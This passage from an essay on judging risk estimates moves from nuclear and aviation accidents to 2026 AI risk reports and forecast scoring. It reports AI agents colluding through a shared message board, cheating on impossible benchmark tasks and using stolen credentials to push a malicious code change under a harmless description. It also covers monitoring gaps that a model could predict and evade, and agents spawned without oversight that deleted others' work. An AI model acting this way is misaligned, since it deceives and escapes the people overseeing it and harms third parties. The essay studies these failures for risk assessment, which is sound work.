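If a tenth of each pump's failures come from something the pumps share, such as a valve that a technician left shut, shared causes disable both pumps 1 time in 1,000. The total risk is then about 11 times the original figure, although each pump on its own is as reliable as before. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that damaged the cables of many safety systems at once.

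A missing branch can be just as serious. Suppose a relief valve opens whenever the plant loses its main cooling. The valve sticks open 1 time in 100, letting water escape, and operators misread the leak 1 time in 10. This path then damages the core in 1 of every 1,000 losses of main cooling. If the analysts left it out, the true risk is again 11 times their figure, even if every number in their tree is correct. Analysts can also leave out ways to prevent the damage. At Browns Ferry, operators used a pump that normally served the control rods to help keep a reactor core covered with water.

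### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The best-known early use of these methods is the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. The nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen directed the study, and his team analysed two reactors in detail to reach the estimate mentioned earlier, one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites.

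In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but that the uncertainty around them was "greatly understated". The data were thin, and the group criticised the study's treatment of shared causes and human behaviour. It still thought the tree methods were sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. That March, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, though very little radioactive material escaped.

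American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was 1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁵⁰⁰, or about 2.5%. At ten times that rate, it would have been about 22%. The accident was therefore about nine times as likely at the higher rate. That is substantial evidence for the higher rate, but far weaker than the evidence Challenger gave for the shuttle engineers' estimate over their managers', where the factor was 890.

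How far a forecast should have moved depends on the uncertainty that Lewis's group had criticised. A reader can treat the study as if it were a record of past operation. A confident reader might count it as 20,000 reactor-years with one melt, and a doubtful reader as only 1,000 reactor-years with a twentieth of a melt. Both start with an estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Adding one melt in 500 reactor-years raises the confident reader's estimate to 2 in 20,500, or about 1 in 10,000, and the doubtful reader's to 1.05 in 1,500, or about 1 in 1,400.

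The causes of the accident were more informative than this arithmetic. It began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, so the operators thought the valve had shut, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. Water escaped for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically to replace it, but the operators turned them down because an instrument reading made them think the system was too full.

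Rasmussen's team had included most of the failures that contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Their trees covered relief valves sticking open and technicians leaving backup valves shut, both of which happened there. They had also found that small leaks and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that regulators worried about. But the reactor at Three Mile Island came from a different manufacturer than the ones they had analysed, and its relief valve opened more readily. Their analysis of operators also dealt mainly with failures to do something necessary, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island interfered with a working safety system because they had misunderstood what was happening in the reactor.

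The accident was evidence against the study's estimate, but it improved the standing of the method. An NRC inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin urged the agency to rely much more on quantitative risk analysis, and in 1988 the NRC asked the owners of all American nuclear plants to check them for weaknesses of this kind. Someone who knew only the outcome could have concluded that the study was probably too optimistic, but investigators who knew the causes could also say which branches to add to its tree, and that a tree drawn for one design might not fit another.

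### The Boeing 737 MAX

Sometimes investigators find a false premise quickly and people still underestimate the risk. The Boeing 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could set it off. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds.

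The event tree here has only two steps, in which a sensor fails and the crew then either copes or doesn't. The danger of a faulty sensor therefore depends on how many crews fail to cope, and Boeing had only weak evidence about whether that was closer to 1 in 10,000 or to half. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the simulator tests behind Boeing's assumption about crews had not reproduced a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several alarms. Congressional investigators later reported that one Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had considered the result catastrophic.

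On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off the software on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling this situation. In December the FAA estimated that, if the software wasn't changed, about 15 such crashes would occur over the life of a fleet of 4,800 planes. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the change. On March 10, 2019, the same software contributed to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157 people.

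The FAA's forecast of 15 crashes, though alarming, was probably much too low. If each of the 4,800 planes flies for 30 years, 15 crashes is about one per 9,600 plane-years. Roughly 350 planes were in service between the FAA's estimate and the second crash, and they accumulated about 93 plane-years in that time. At the FAA's estimated rate, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1%.

The FAA had assumed that about 99 crews in 100 would cope. By December, two crews had faced the fault. The first landed with the help of a third pilot in the cockpit, and the second crashed in the same plane the next day. If only 1 crew in 100 fails, the chance that at least one of two crews fails is about 2%. The FAA could reply that neither crew had received its new instructions, but the Ethiopian crew had. They followed them at first by cutting the power to the motor that was pushing the nose down,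 but they couldn't move the controls by hand at that speed. After they restored the power, the software pushed the nose down again.

The FAA had found the premise that failed, but replaced it with a milder one for which it had little more evidence. An investigation can show where a risk comes from without showing how large it is. Measuring the size of this risk required testing ordinary crews with the alarms sounding.

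### Checking the premises of the AI estimates

Anthropic's risk reports list many of their premises as claims, though they don't contain fault trees with numbers. The means, motive and opportunity in METR's May report can also serve as premises. The table compares some of these premises with what people learned in 2026.

| Premise | Who relied on it | What came to light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
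| People exempt from the biological filters are vetted | Anthropic, February | About 50,000 contractors were outside the filters, and many of the firms supplying them screened people poorly | Contradicted |
| Models have limited opportunity to collude | Anthropic, February | OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages through a shared system | Contradicted at OpenAI, untouched at Anthropic |
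| A model's written reasoning is good evidence of its aims | Anthropic, February | Errors in training exposed some of this reasoning to grading | Partly contradicted |
| Older models with dangerous goals would have given warning signs | Anthropic, April | A serious intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months | Partly contradicted |
| Models do not consistently pursue dangerous goals | Anthropic, February to August | The known intrusions came from narrow pursuit of a task | Untouched |
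| Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Anthropic, August | OpenAI's agents wrote down their plans to cheat | Weakly supported |
| Anthropic would probably stop a harmful model inside the company | Anthropic, August | Staff noticed some unmonitored agents only after one deleted other people's work | Partly contradicted |
| Agents could start a small rogue deployment | METR, May | About 1,200 agents coordinated for days without permission | Supported, if this counts as a rogue deployment |
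| Agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust | METR, May | OpenAI took about a week to understand the attack, so it hardly tried to stop it | Untouched |

The missing biological filters are the clearest failure. In February Anthropic listed "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among its protections. Classifier guards are filters that block dangerous exchanges. But outside vendors had vetted the contractors who worked without the filters. The Next Web quotes Anthropic's later finding that many of these vendors could not have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors", its term for people in the less sophisticated of its two weapons threat categories. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors before April 2026.

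If Anthropic's estimate is drawn as an event tree, it has a branch for people who trick the filters but none for people whose requests never reach them. One setting turned off both the filters and the logging, so the two shared a cause of failure. Suppose the filters stop 95% of dangerous requests, and a tenth of the people making such requests could get in as contractors. Then 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%, of dangerous requests get through, almost three times the 5% in the original tree.

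Anthropic found no clear misuse, but it still counted the eleven months without filters against the February rating when it revised that rating. Someone who checks an estimate's premises would do the same, while someone who judges estimates only by outcomes would count those months in the rating's favour.

The problem with written reasoning is smaller for the February estimate than for the April estimate. The February report was mostly about Claude Opus 4.6, while the April estimate was for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers read a model's reasoning to learn what it is trying to do, but if the program that grades the model during training can also see the reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever earns a good grade. thezvi quotes Anthropic's estimates that the grading program accidentally had access to the reasoning in 0.2% of training episodes for Opus 4.6 and 5.1% for Mythos Preview.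 Anthropic concluded that this had made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially harder to monitor.

Anthropic's August argument about monitoring depends on the chances of catching each attempt being independent. The company expected a harmful model to need several attempts and its monitors to catch at least one. One monitor examined a quarter of the potentially consequential steps that coding agents took. If it recognised everything harmful in its sample, its chance of catching at least one of ten randomly placed attempts would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. But Anthropic admitted that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the places its monitoring doesn't cover. If a model made all ten attempts there, this monitor would have almost no chance of catching it.

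The incident with the unmonitored agents was of this kind, though apparently innocent. According to thezvi, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task, and it started other agents in a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out because one of the agents accidentally deleted other jobs.

The failed premises in the table are mostly about safeguards and detection. Anthropic's misalignment rating depends most on the premise that its models don't consistently pursue dangerous goals, and no direct evidence contradicts that premise. But much of the support for it is that Anthropic has looked for such goals and not found them. Each discovery that Anthropic was looking less carefully than it thought weakens this support, even if the discovery has nothing to do with goals.

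People can also test premises without waiting for an incident. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes how a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and trying to work out how to start a rogue deployment unnoticed. thezvi reports that a METR staff member also tested the monitoring described in August and found several new weaknesses. None were as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about, but those known weaknesses are also a reason for concern.

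A premise can also stop being true without any incident. In October, METR thought the misalignment risk was low mainly because capabilities were limited. But Anthropic's clearest tests no longer registered improvements, and the company said, in a passage Axios quotes, that this made it less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones. Capabilities could therefore improve enough to make the rating wrong before anything visible happened.

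### Investigators know how the story ends

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker compares an accident to a tunnel. The people inside see only what is around them at each moment, while investigators stand outside and can see the whole route and its exit. Dekker argues that investigators construct causes rather than find them, by choosing from many events the ones that lead neatly to the accident. David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, and the physician Richard Cook warn that people tend to accept a simple first story, usually that someone made an error, and stop before asking why the action seemed sensible at the time.

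This would make the causes an investigation finds much weaker evidence. In the example at the start of this section, when there was no oversight, investigators reported one only 10% of the time. If hindsight pushes that rate to 70%, a report of an oversight raises the outsider's 51% only to about 55%. Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight give reason to worry that the actual rate is well above 10%.

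The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was vulnerable to this problem. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list several chances OpenAI missed. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it shouldn't have had. On June 27 another team followed up an automated alert and found activity connected to the message board. On July 5 an outage on the board set off a security incident. The attack on Hugging Face began six days later.

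These warnings may have been harder to recognize at the time than they are in a list that ends with the attack. OpenAI runs enormous numbers of agents, and its security teams may have been handling many alerts that came to nothing. Jackson and Ford don't say how many alerts like these there were that spring. Ignoring them was a serious failure if there were three, but a much more ordinary one if there were three thousand, though OpenAI would then have needed a better way of sorting its alerts.

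Knowing how the incident ended also affected which transcripts were selected. METR reports that OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 by searching for signs of the steps in the intrusion. That is a sensible way to study a break-in, but it tends to make the break-in look central to everything the agents were doing. On the last visit, the investigators received almost 1,200 transcripts, selected because the agents had interacted with the message board. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that their understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" with the fuller data. They had also thought that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but learned that it was an agent's name.

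Checking premises is less vulnerable to hindsight than asking what caused an accident, as long as the assessor wrote the premises down beforehand. Boeing had assumed before the crashes that pilots would respond within about four seconds, so investigators didn't have to invent that assumption to fit the outcome. They could also have tested it on pilots who didn't know the test's purpose. If the assessor left no list of premises, investigators have to reconstruct one, and they will naturally include the premise that failed.

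Investigators can also look for the same fault where nothing went wrong. If half of all plants leave a backup valve shut and hardly any of them have accidents, the shut valve explains less than it seemed to. Anthropic did something similar when it searched more widely for intrusions, since many of the transcripts it searched had nothing to do with cybersecurity. It found no further cases, which suggests that the four known ones depended on unusual conditions, such as a test with an accidental internet connection. However, the search would have missed any that the first scan or Claude did not detect.

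### Failures that nobody could have foreseen

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. No tree of possible failures can list every combination. Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island, which isn't ideal because a similar reactor in Ohio had a milder version of the same events in 1977. His general argument doesn't depend on that example.

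John Downer, another sociologist, describes a different kind of failure. He calls it an epistemic accident, one that happens because an assumption about how the world works turns out to be false, even though engineers had good reasons to believe it. His main example is a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof over Hawaii in 1988. Engineers had expected that a crack in the plane's skin would open a small flap and release the pressure safely. Instead, many tiny cracks joined up. One flight attendant died, and the pilots landed the plane.

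If Perrow or Downer is right about an accident, investigators may find a false premise in an estimate that was as good as anyone could have made. They should then correct the estimate without blaming the assessor. Downer also thinks there is little to learn from an unlucky combination of small failures, because it will probably never happen again in the same form. He thinks there is more to learn from a false assumption about metal fatigue, because it affects every plane designed on it and the accident will recur until somebody corrects the assumption.

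Some causes of the Hugging Face attack were easier to foresee than others. It was not very hard to foresee that the agents could communicate. METR understood that Artifactory, the software through which they downloaded programs, wasn't designed to isolate its users from one another, and all the agents were using the same copy. The experiments in which agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others were much harder to foresee. It would have been reasonable to assume that an agent trained to get a good score would not give up its own. Any risk estimate by another developer that relies on this assumption is now less reliable, even for models that have never misbehaved.

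Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in new technologies, where engineers have had less time to discover which of their assumptions are false. AI is a new technology, so finding every listed premise true should raise confidence in an AI estimate less than it would for an old aircraft design, because the list for AI probably leaves out more premises that matter. Ord and colleagues' formula includes a probability that the argument behind an estimate is flawed, and that probability has to cover missing premises as well as false ones.

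### Investigations that the company controls

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island could compel people to testify, and American air crash investigators can issue subpoenas. METR and Redwood Research went to OpenAI by invitation. Jackson and Ford object that a company with strong financial incentives chose the investigators and what they could see.

The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published its view of what such an investigation needs. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, examine training data, and find out whether the developer's planned fixes would address the underlying causes. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

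METR couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Anyone estimating the risk of a catastrophe would want the answers to all three. OpenAI asked to add one question, whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. METR found that it had, because perhaps 30% to 40% of the benchmark's tasks were impossible.

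The investigators are probably right that a faulty benchmark encouraged the agents to cheat, but they didn't ask about training, so readers learn almost nothing about whether faulty training did too. Someone who thought before the inquiry that there was a 50% chance of a serious fault in training should still think so, since the investigators would have written much the same report either way.

METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and other copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's account didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. METR saw no case of Sol lying, but wasn't confident that it would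 have noticed. This problem is most likely to have affected the findings about the agents' reasoning and honesty. It is much less likely to have affected the number of messages or the finding that the message board existed, because METR could check those against OpenAI's records.

Outside pressure can still bring out facts a company has missed. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three intrusions it had disclosed in July were the only ones. There was a fourth, which Anthropic discovered because it was collecting transcripts to give to METR.

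Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. It can still remove confidential details. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

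That may be a good reason, and METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. If the conclusions turn out to be wrong, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the evidence was misleading or METR misread it.

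## The view that only a long record can judge an estimator

An investigation examines one estimate at a time. Many people who study forecasting would rather examine the estimator, the person or organisation that produces the estimates, by comparing a long series of its forecasts with what happened. After one incident, they would ask how often harm occurs when this developer says 1 in 1,000, rather than whether that one estimate was right.

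A long record can show whether an estimator is calibrated, but calibration is not enough. An assessor who gives every model the average risk can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. Scoring rules measure both calibration and the ability to make that distinction.

### Scoring one forecast

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty, so lower scores are better. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

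Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best average score by stating what they believe. Suppose someone believes a harm has probability q but states p. The Brier score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the best choice is p = q. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were just the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, someone who believed a harm was 1% likely would do best by saying 0%.

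Suppose two assessors estimate the chance that a developer's models will cause some harm this year. One says 1% and the other says 5%.

| | Said 1% | Said 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the harm occurs | 0.9801 | 0.9025 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Logarithmic score if the harm occurs | 4.61 | 3.00 |
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't | 0.010 | 0.051 |

Each assessor's score depends far more on whether the harm occurred than on which number the assessor chose. If 1% is correct, the assessor who said so will get a terrible score one year in 100 and lose to the one who said 5%. In the other 99 years, the assessor who said 1% scores better, but someone who carelessly said 0% would score better still.

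The choice of scoring rule matters for rare events. After the loss of Challenger, the engineers' 1 in 100 gets a Brier score of 0.98 for that flight and the managers' 1 in 100,000 gets 0.99998, which is nearly the same. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 11.5. The difference of 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1,000, because the loss was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' figure. The difference between two logarithmic scores is always the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding up these scores over many forecasts gives the same evidence as multiplying the likelihood ratios, or as Shafer's repeated bets. Under the logarithmic rule, anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

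### The 2016 election

A well-known recent dispute about a single forecast followed the 2016 US presidential election. FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting website, gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning. Other models gave him 15%, 8%, 2% and less than 1%, and betting markets gave him 18%. When Trump won, Quanta Magazine (2016) wrote that he had "made a mockery" of the modelers' predictions. Silver told the Harvard Gazette (2017) that a 30% chance is "a pretty likely occurrence" and that people shouldn't have been so surprised.

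Silver's defence is sound for 29%, but it weakens as the stated probability falls. Trump's win was about 14 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's 29% forecast as under the 2% forecast, which is substantial evidence for FiveThirtyEight's. It was only about twice as likely as under the 15% forecast, which is very little evidence. One forecaster who had given Hillary Clinton a 98% chance spent a lot of time considering what went wrong, and later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the general public was "at best a disservice".

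The scores show that one election is weak evidence of skill. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score was 0.50, and the model that gave Trump a 2% chance scored 0.96. Someone who knew nothing about politics and said 50% would have scored 0.25 and beaten them both. A Trump supporter who was certain he would win would have had a perfect score of 0.

### Many estimates at once

Given enough estimates, some unlikely events will probably happen even if every estimate is correct. Suppose 100 assessors each give a different harm a 1% chance, all of them are right, and the harms are independent. The chance that at least one harm occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. So at least one assessor will probably have to explain why a harm they called 1% likely happened, even though their estimate was correct.

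Looking at all 100 together is much more informative. If the estimates are right, four or more harms will occur only about 2% of the time. If each risk is really 5%, four or more will occur about 74% of the time. So one harm among the 100 is no cause for concern, but four would be fairly strong evidence that the assessors as a group were too optimistic, though it would be unclear which of them had erred.

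It matters a lot whether the harms are independent. If a single shared flaw would cause all 100 harms, there is a 1% chance that they all occur and a 99% chance that none do. Seeing 100 harms would then be no more informative than seeing one. AI incidents may well be related in this way. Anthropic's four intrusions all happened in one outside partner's misconfigured tests, so they are closer to one failure than to four.

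### The forecaster's dilemma

People usually examine a forecaster's record only after something terrible has happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that this habit rewards the wrong forecasters. They simulated 10,000 outcomes in which about a third of the variation was predictable. An ideal forecaster knew the predictable part and used it correctly. An "extremist" also knew it but added a large constant to every forecast, and so always predicted something close to a record high.

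Across all outcomes, the ideal forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Lerch and colleagues then kept only the highest 5% of outcomes. On those, the ideal forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's was 1.61, so the forecaster that was worst overall looked like the best.

The same thing happens with probabilities. Suppose exactly one of the 100 harms that each have a 1% chance occurs. Judged on that harm alone, an alarmist who said 50% for everything looks better than a careful assessor who said 1%, with a Brier score of 0.25 against 0.98 (lower is better). Over all 100 harms, the careful assessor averages about 0.01, while the alarmist still averages 0.25.

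An earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a government official to six years in prison each, after a trial over the failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how this sort of scrutiny gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate. If nobody checks a forecast unless the extreme event occurs, exaggerating does them no harm in quiet times and earns them great credit in a crisis.

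Lerch and colleagues recommend never selecting forecasts by their outcomes, but selecting them by what the forecaster said is fine. For example, a reviewer could collect every risk that an assessor put at about 1% and count how many of the harms occurred. By this standard, people who warned of AI systems attacking their tests deserve some credit after the Hugging Face attack, but how much depends on what else they warned of and when they expected such attacks. The rule also protects against the opposite mistake of checking developers' estimates only in quiet years, which would give the best record to a developer who always said "no risk".

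The dilemma is worst when events are hard to predict. In the simulations, once most of the variation was predictable, the ideal forecaster scored best even on the extreme outcomes. Catastrophic AI events are presumably very hard to predict.

### How long a record would take

The main objection to waiting for a long record is that it may come too late. Suppose a developer claims a 1% risk of some harm each year and the true risk is 5%. A year with a harm is 5 times as likely on the true figure as on the claimed one. A year without a harm is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, times as likely. To combine the years, we multiply these factors, or add their logarithms. Since the harm occurs in 5% of years, the average gain per year is

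0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.0805 − 0.0392 = 0.0413

Suppose we want a likelihood ratio of 20, which would take someone from even odds to about 95% confidence that the developer's figure is too low. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.00, and 3.00/0.0413 is about 73. So reaching that ratio takes about 73 developer-years on average, where a developer-year is one developer operating for one year.

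This figure depends heavily on luck. Two harms in the first seven years would be enough evidence that the developer was too optimistic, and so would three in the first 47. But in 73 years at 5% a year we should expect three or four harms, so that evidence would consist largely of harms that a better estimate might have helped to prevent. We can't wait for such a record when the harm is a catastrophe.

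A developer who is telling the truth has to wait even longer. If the risk really is 1%, it takes about 121 developer-years on average for the record to favour 1% over 5% by a ratio of 20. Smaller risks take longer to test. Showing that a claimed 1 in 1,000 is really 1 in 200 would take about 740 developer-years.

A cleverer scoring rule wouldn't help much. Lerch and colleagues point to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that no test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses beats a likelihood-ratio test with the same data and false-alarm rate. The calculation above already uses the likelihood ratio, so the problem is a shortage of data.

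Forecasts of presidential elections have the same problem, although elections happen on schedule and everyone can see the result. Suppose one forecaster always gives the favourite a 71% chance, and that is the true chance. It takes five or six elections, or about 22 years, to distinguish this forecaster from a rival who always says 98%. If the rival says 85%, it takes 47 elections, or nearly 190 years. The title of Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, is therefore cautious. Forecasters also predict the result in each state, but these predictions are not 50 independent tests, because a polling error in one state often occurs in its neighbours too. Trump won Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania together, for example.

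Combining several AI developers' records shortens the wait. If the four companies whose agents METR assessed in the spring of 2026 all made the same claim and had the same true risk, their combined record would reach 73 developer-years in about 18 years. But AI systems change within months. The Claude model that Anthropic assessed in February 2026 had two successors by June, both more capable.

Defenders of long records can reply that an assessor builds up a record across different models, just as a weather forecaster builds one up across different days. This reply is fair as long as the assessor keeps using similar methods on similar problems. It's less convincing for AI. Anthropic changed the scope of its misalignment estimate between February and April, and a method that worked on models that could not hide their aims may fail on models that can hide them.

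### Scoring assessors on smaller events

A partial remedy is to score assessors on things that happen often. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert predictions, has done this for AI and biological risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate forecasts).

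The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others could also use AI language models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. Among those who also had AI, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

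The median forecaster had expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%. This ordering may reflect a difference in skill, but there were only 17 virologists and all the forecasts concerned a single trial.

The respondents had also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nobody will be able to tell from 2028 alone which estimate was better, because a year without an outbreak is almost equally likely under either. But the trial did test one of the beliefs behind the estimates, about how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. It took months, while a record of outbreaks long enough to judge the estimates would take centuries.

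An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, linked epidemic risk in advance to a smaller question about AI's abilities. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that an OpenAI model had already done so by April 2025.

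The experts' own answers then seemed to imply a fivefold increase. Yet the forecasters in the laboratory study, which began later, still gave a median estimate of 0.3%. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that writing down how an event should change an estimate doesn't guarantee that anyone will change it.

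Skill at the small questions may not carry over to the large ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have now resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on those 38 had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so knowing who had done well so far would not have helped anyone decide whether to trust the optimists or the pessimists about extinction.

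Superforecasters were worse than domain experts at predicting how fast AI would improve on tests, but apparently better at predicting how little it would help novices in a laboratory. In 2022, they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. An assessor's record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the other.

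Individual forecasters in the 2022 study also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A complacent forecaster looks skilled on a record like that, and most AI risk assessors have that kind of record so far.

Forecasts about the incidents themselves can resolve quickly. Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, has a question on whether anyone will confirm before 2027 that the agents in the Hugging Face attack copied any of OpenAI's model weights out of the company. In September 2026 its 14 forecasters put the chance at 7%. If the question resolves "no", they will get an excellent Brier score of 0.005, but forecasts of 2% or 10% would also score very well. The question also requires confirmation, and OpenAI kept the compromise of its own infrastructure out of METR's investigation.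 Weights could therefore have left the company without anyone outside learning of it, in which case the question could still resolve "no" and the forecasters would score well.

Even a large collection of such forecasts would leave open how closely the lesser events resemble a catastrophe or lead to one.

### How complete the incident records are

A long record is only useful if it includes the harms that happened. Suppose a developer claims a yearly risk of 1%, the true risk is 5%, and only one harm in five ever becomes public. The public record will look like that of a developer whose true risk is 1% and whose harms all become public, however many years it covers.

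For most AI harms, nobody knows what share becomes public. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days, as well as their annual mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies mainly on news coverage.

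From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123. Allowing for late news reports raised it to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the state's reports. The two classifications matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. That is a score of 0.062 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the mismatch is expected because journalists ignore minor bumps that companies must report to the state. But monthly forecasts of collisions scored against the database would have been scored against data close to noise.

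People who knew the industry did better with the same database. By reading individual reports, Abraham and colleagues could identify when Waymo and Cruise began operating in California and when Cruise stopped. These dates showed changes in how much the cars were driving, which is part of what a risk estimate needs, but they didn't show how dangerous each mile was.

Company filings provide even less information about incidents. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) matched 307 incidents from the same database to 21 companies listed in the United States, then searched the companies' main regulatory filings from the 12 months after each incident. The filings specifically mentioned only four incidents (1.3%) and mentioned a legal consequence of three more. For 278 others, they discussed the general type of technology or harm but not the incident.

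The few incidents that companies disclosed tended to have cost money or led to formal legal action. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million from its Cruise business. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that leaving out the other incidents is not evidence of lawbreaking, because companies generally have to disclose only what would matter to investors. They found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents, but with only seven disclosures they could hardly have detected such a pattern.

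The 1.3% is a share of incidents that were already public, so neither it nor the database covers failures that stayed inside companies. The study also left out 243 incidents that involved private companies, a category that included OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. British filings rarely disclose harm either. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski, 2026) used language models to search 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in the United Kingdom. By 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only seven in the whole collection disclosed that AI had caused any harm.

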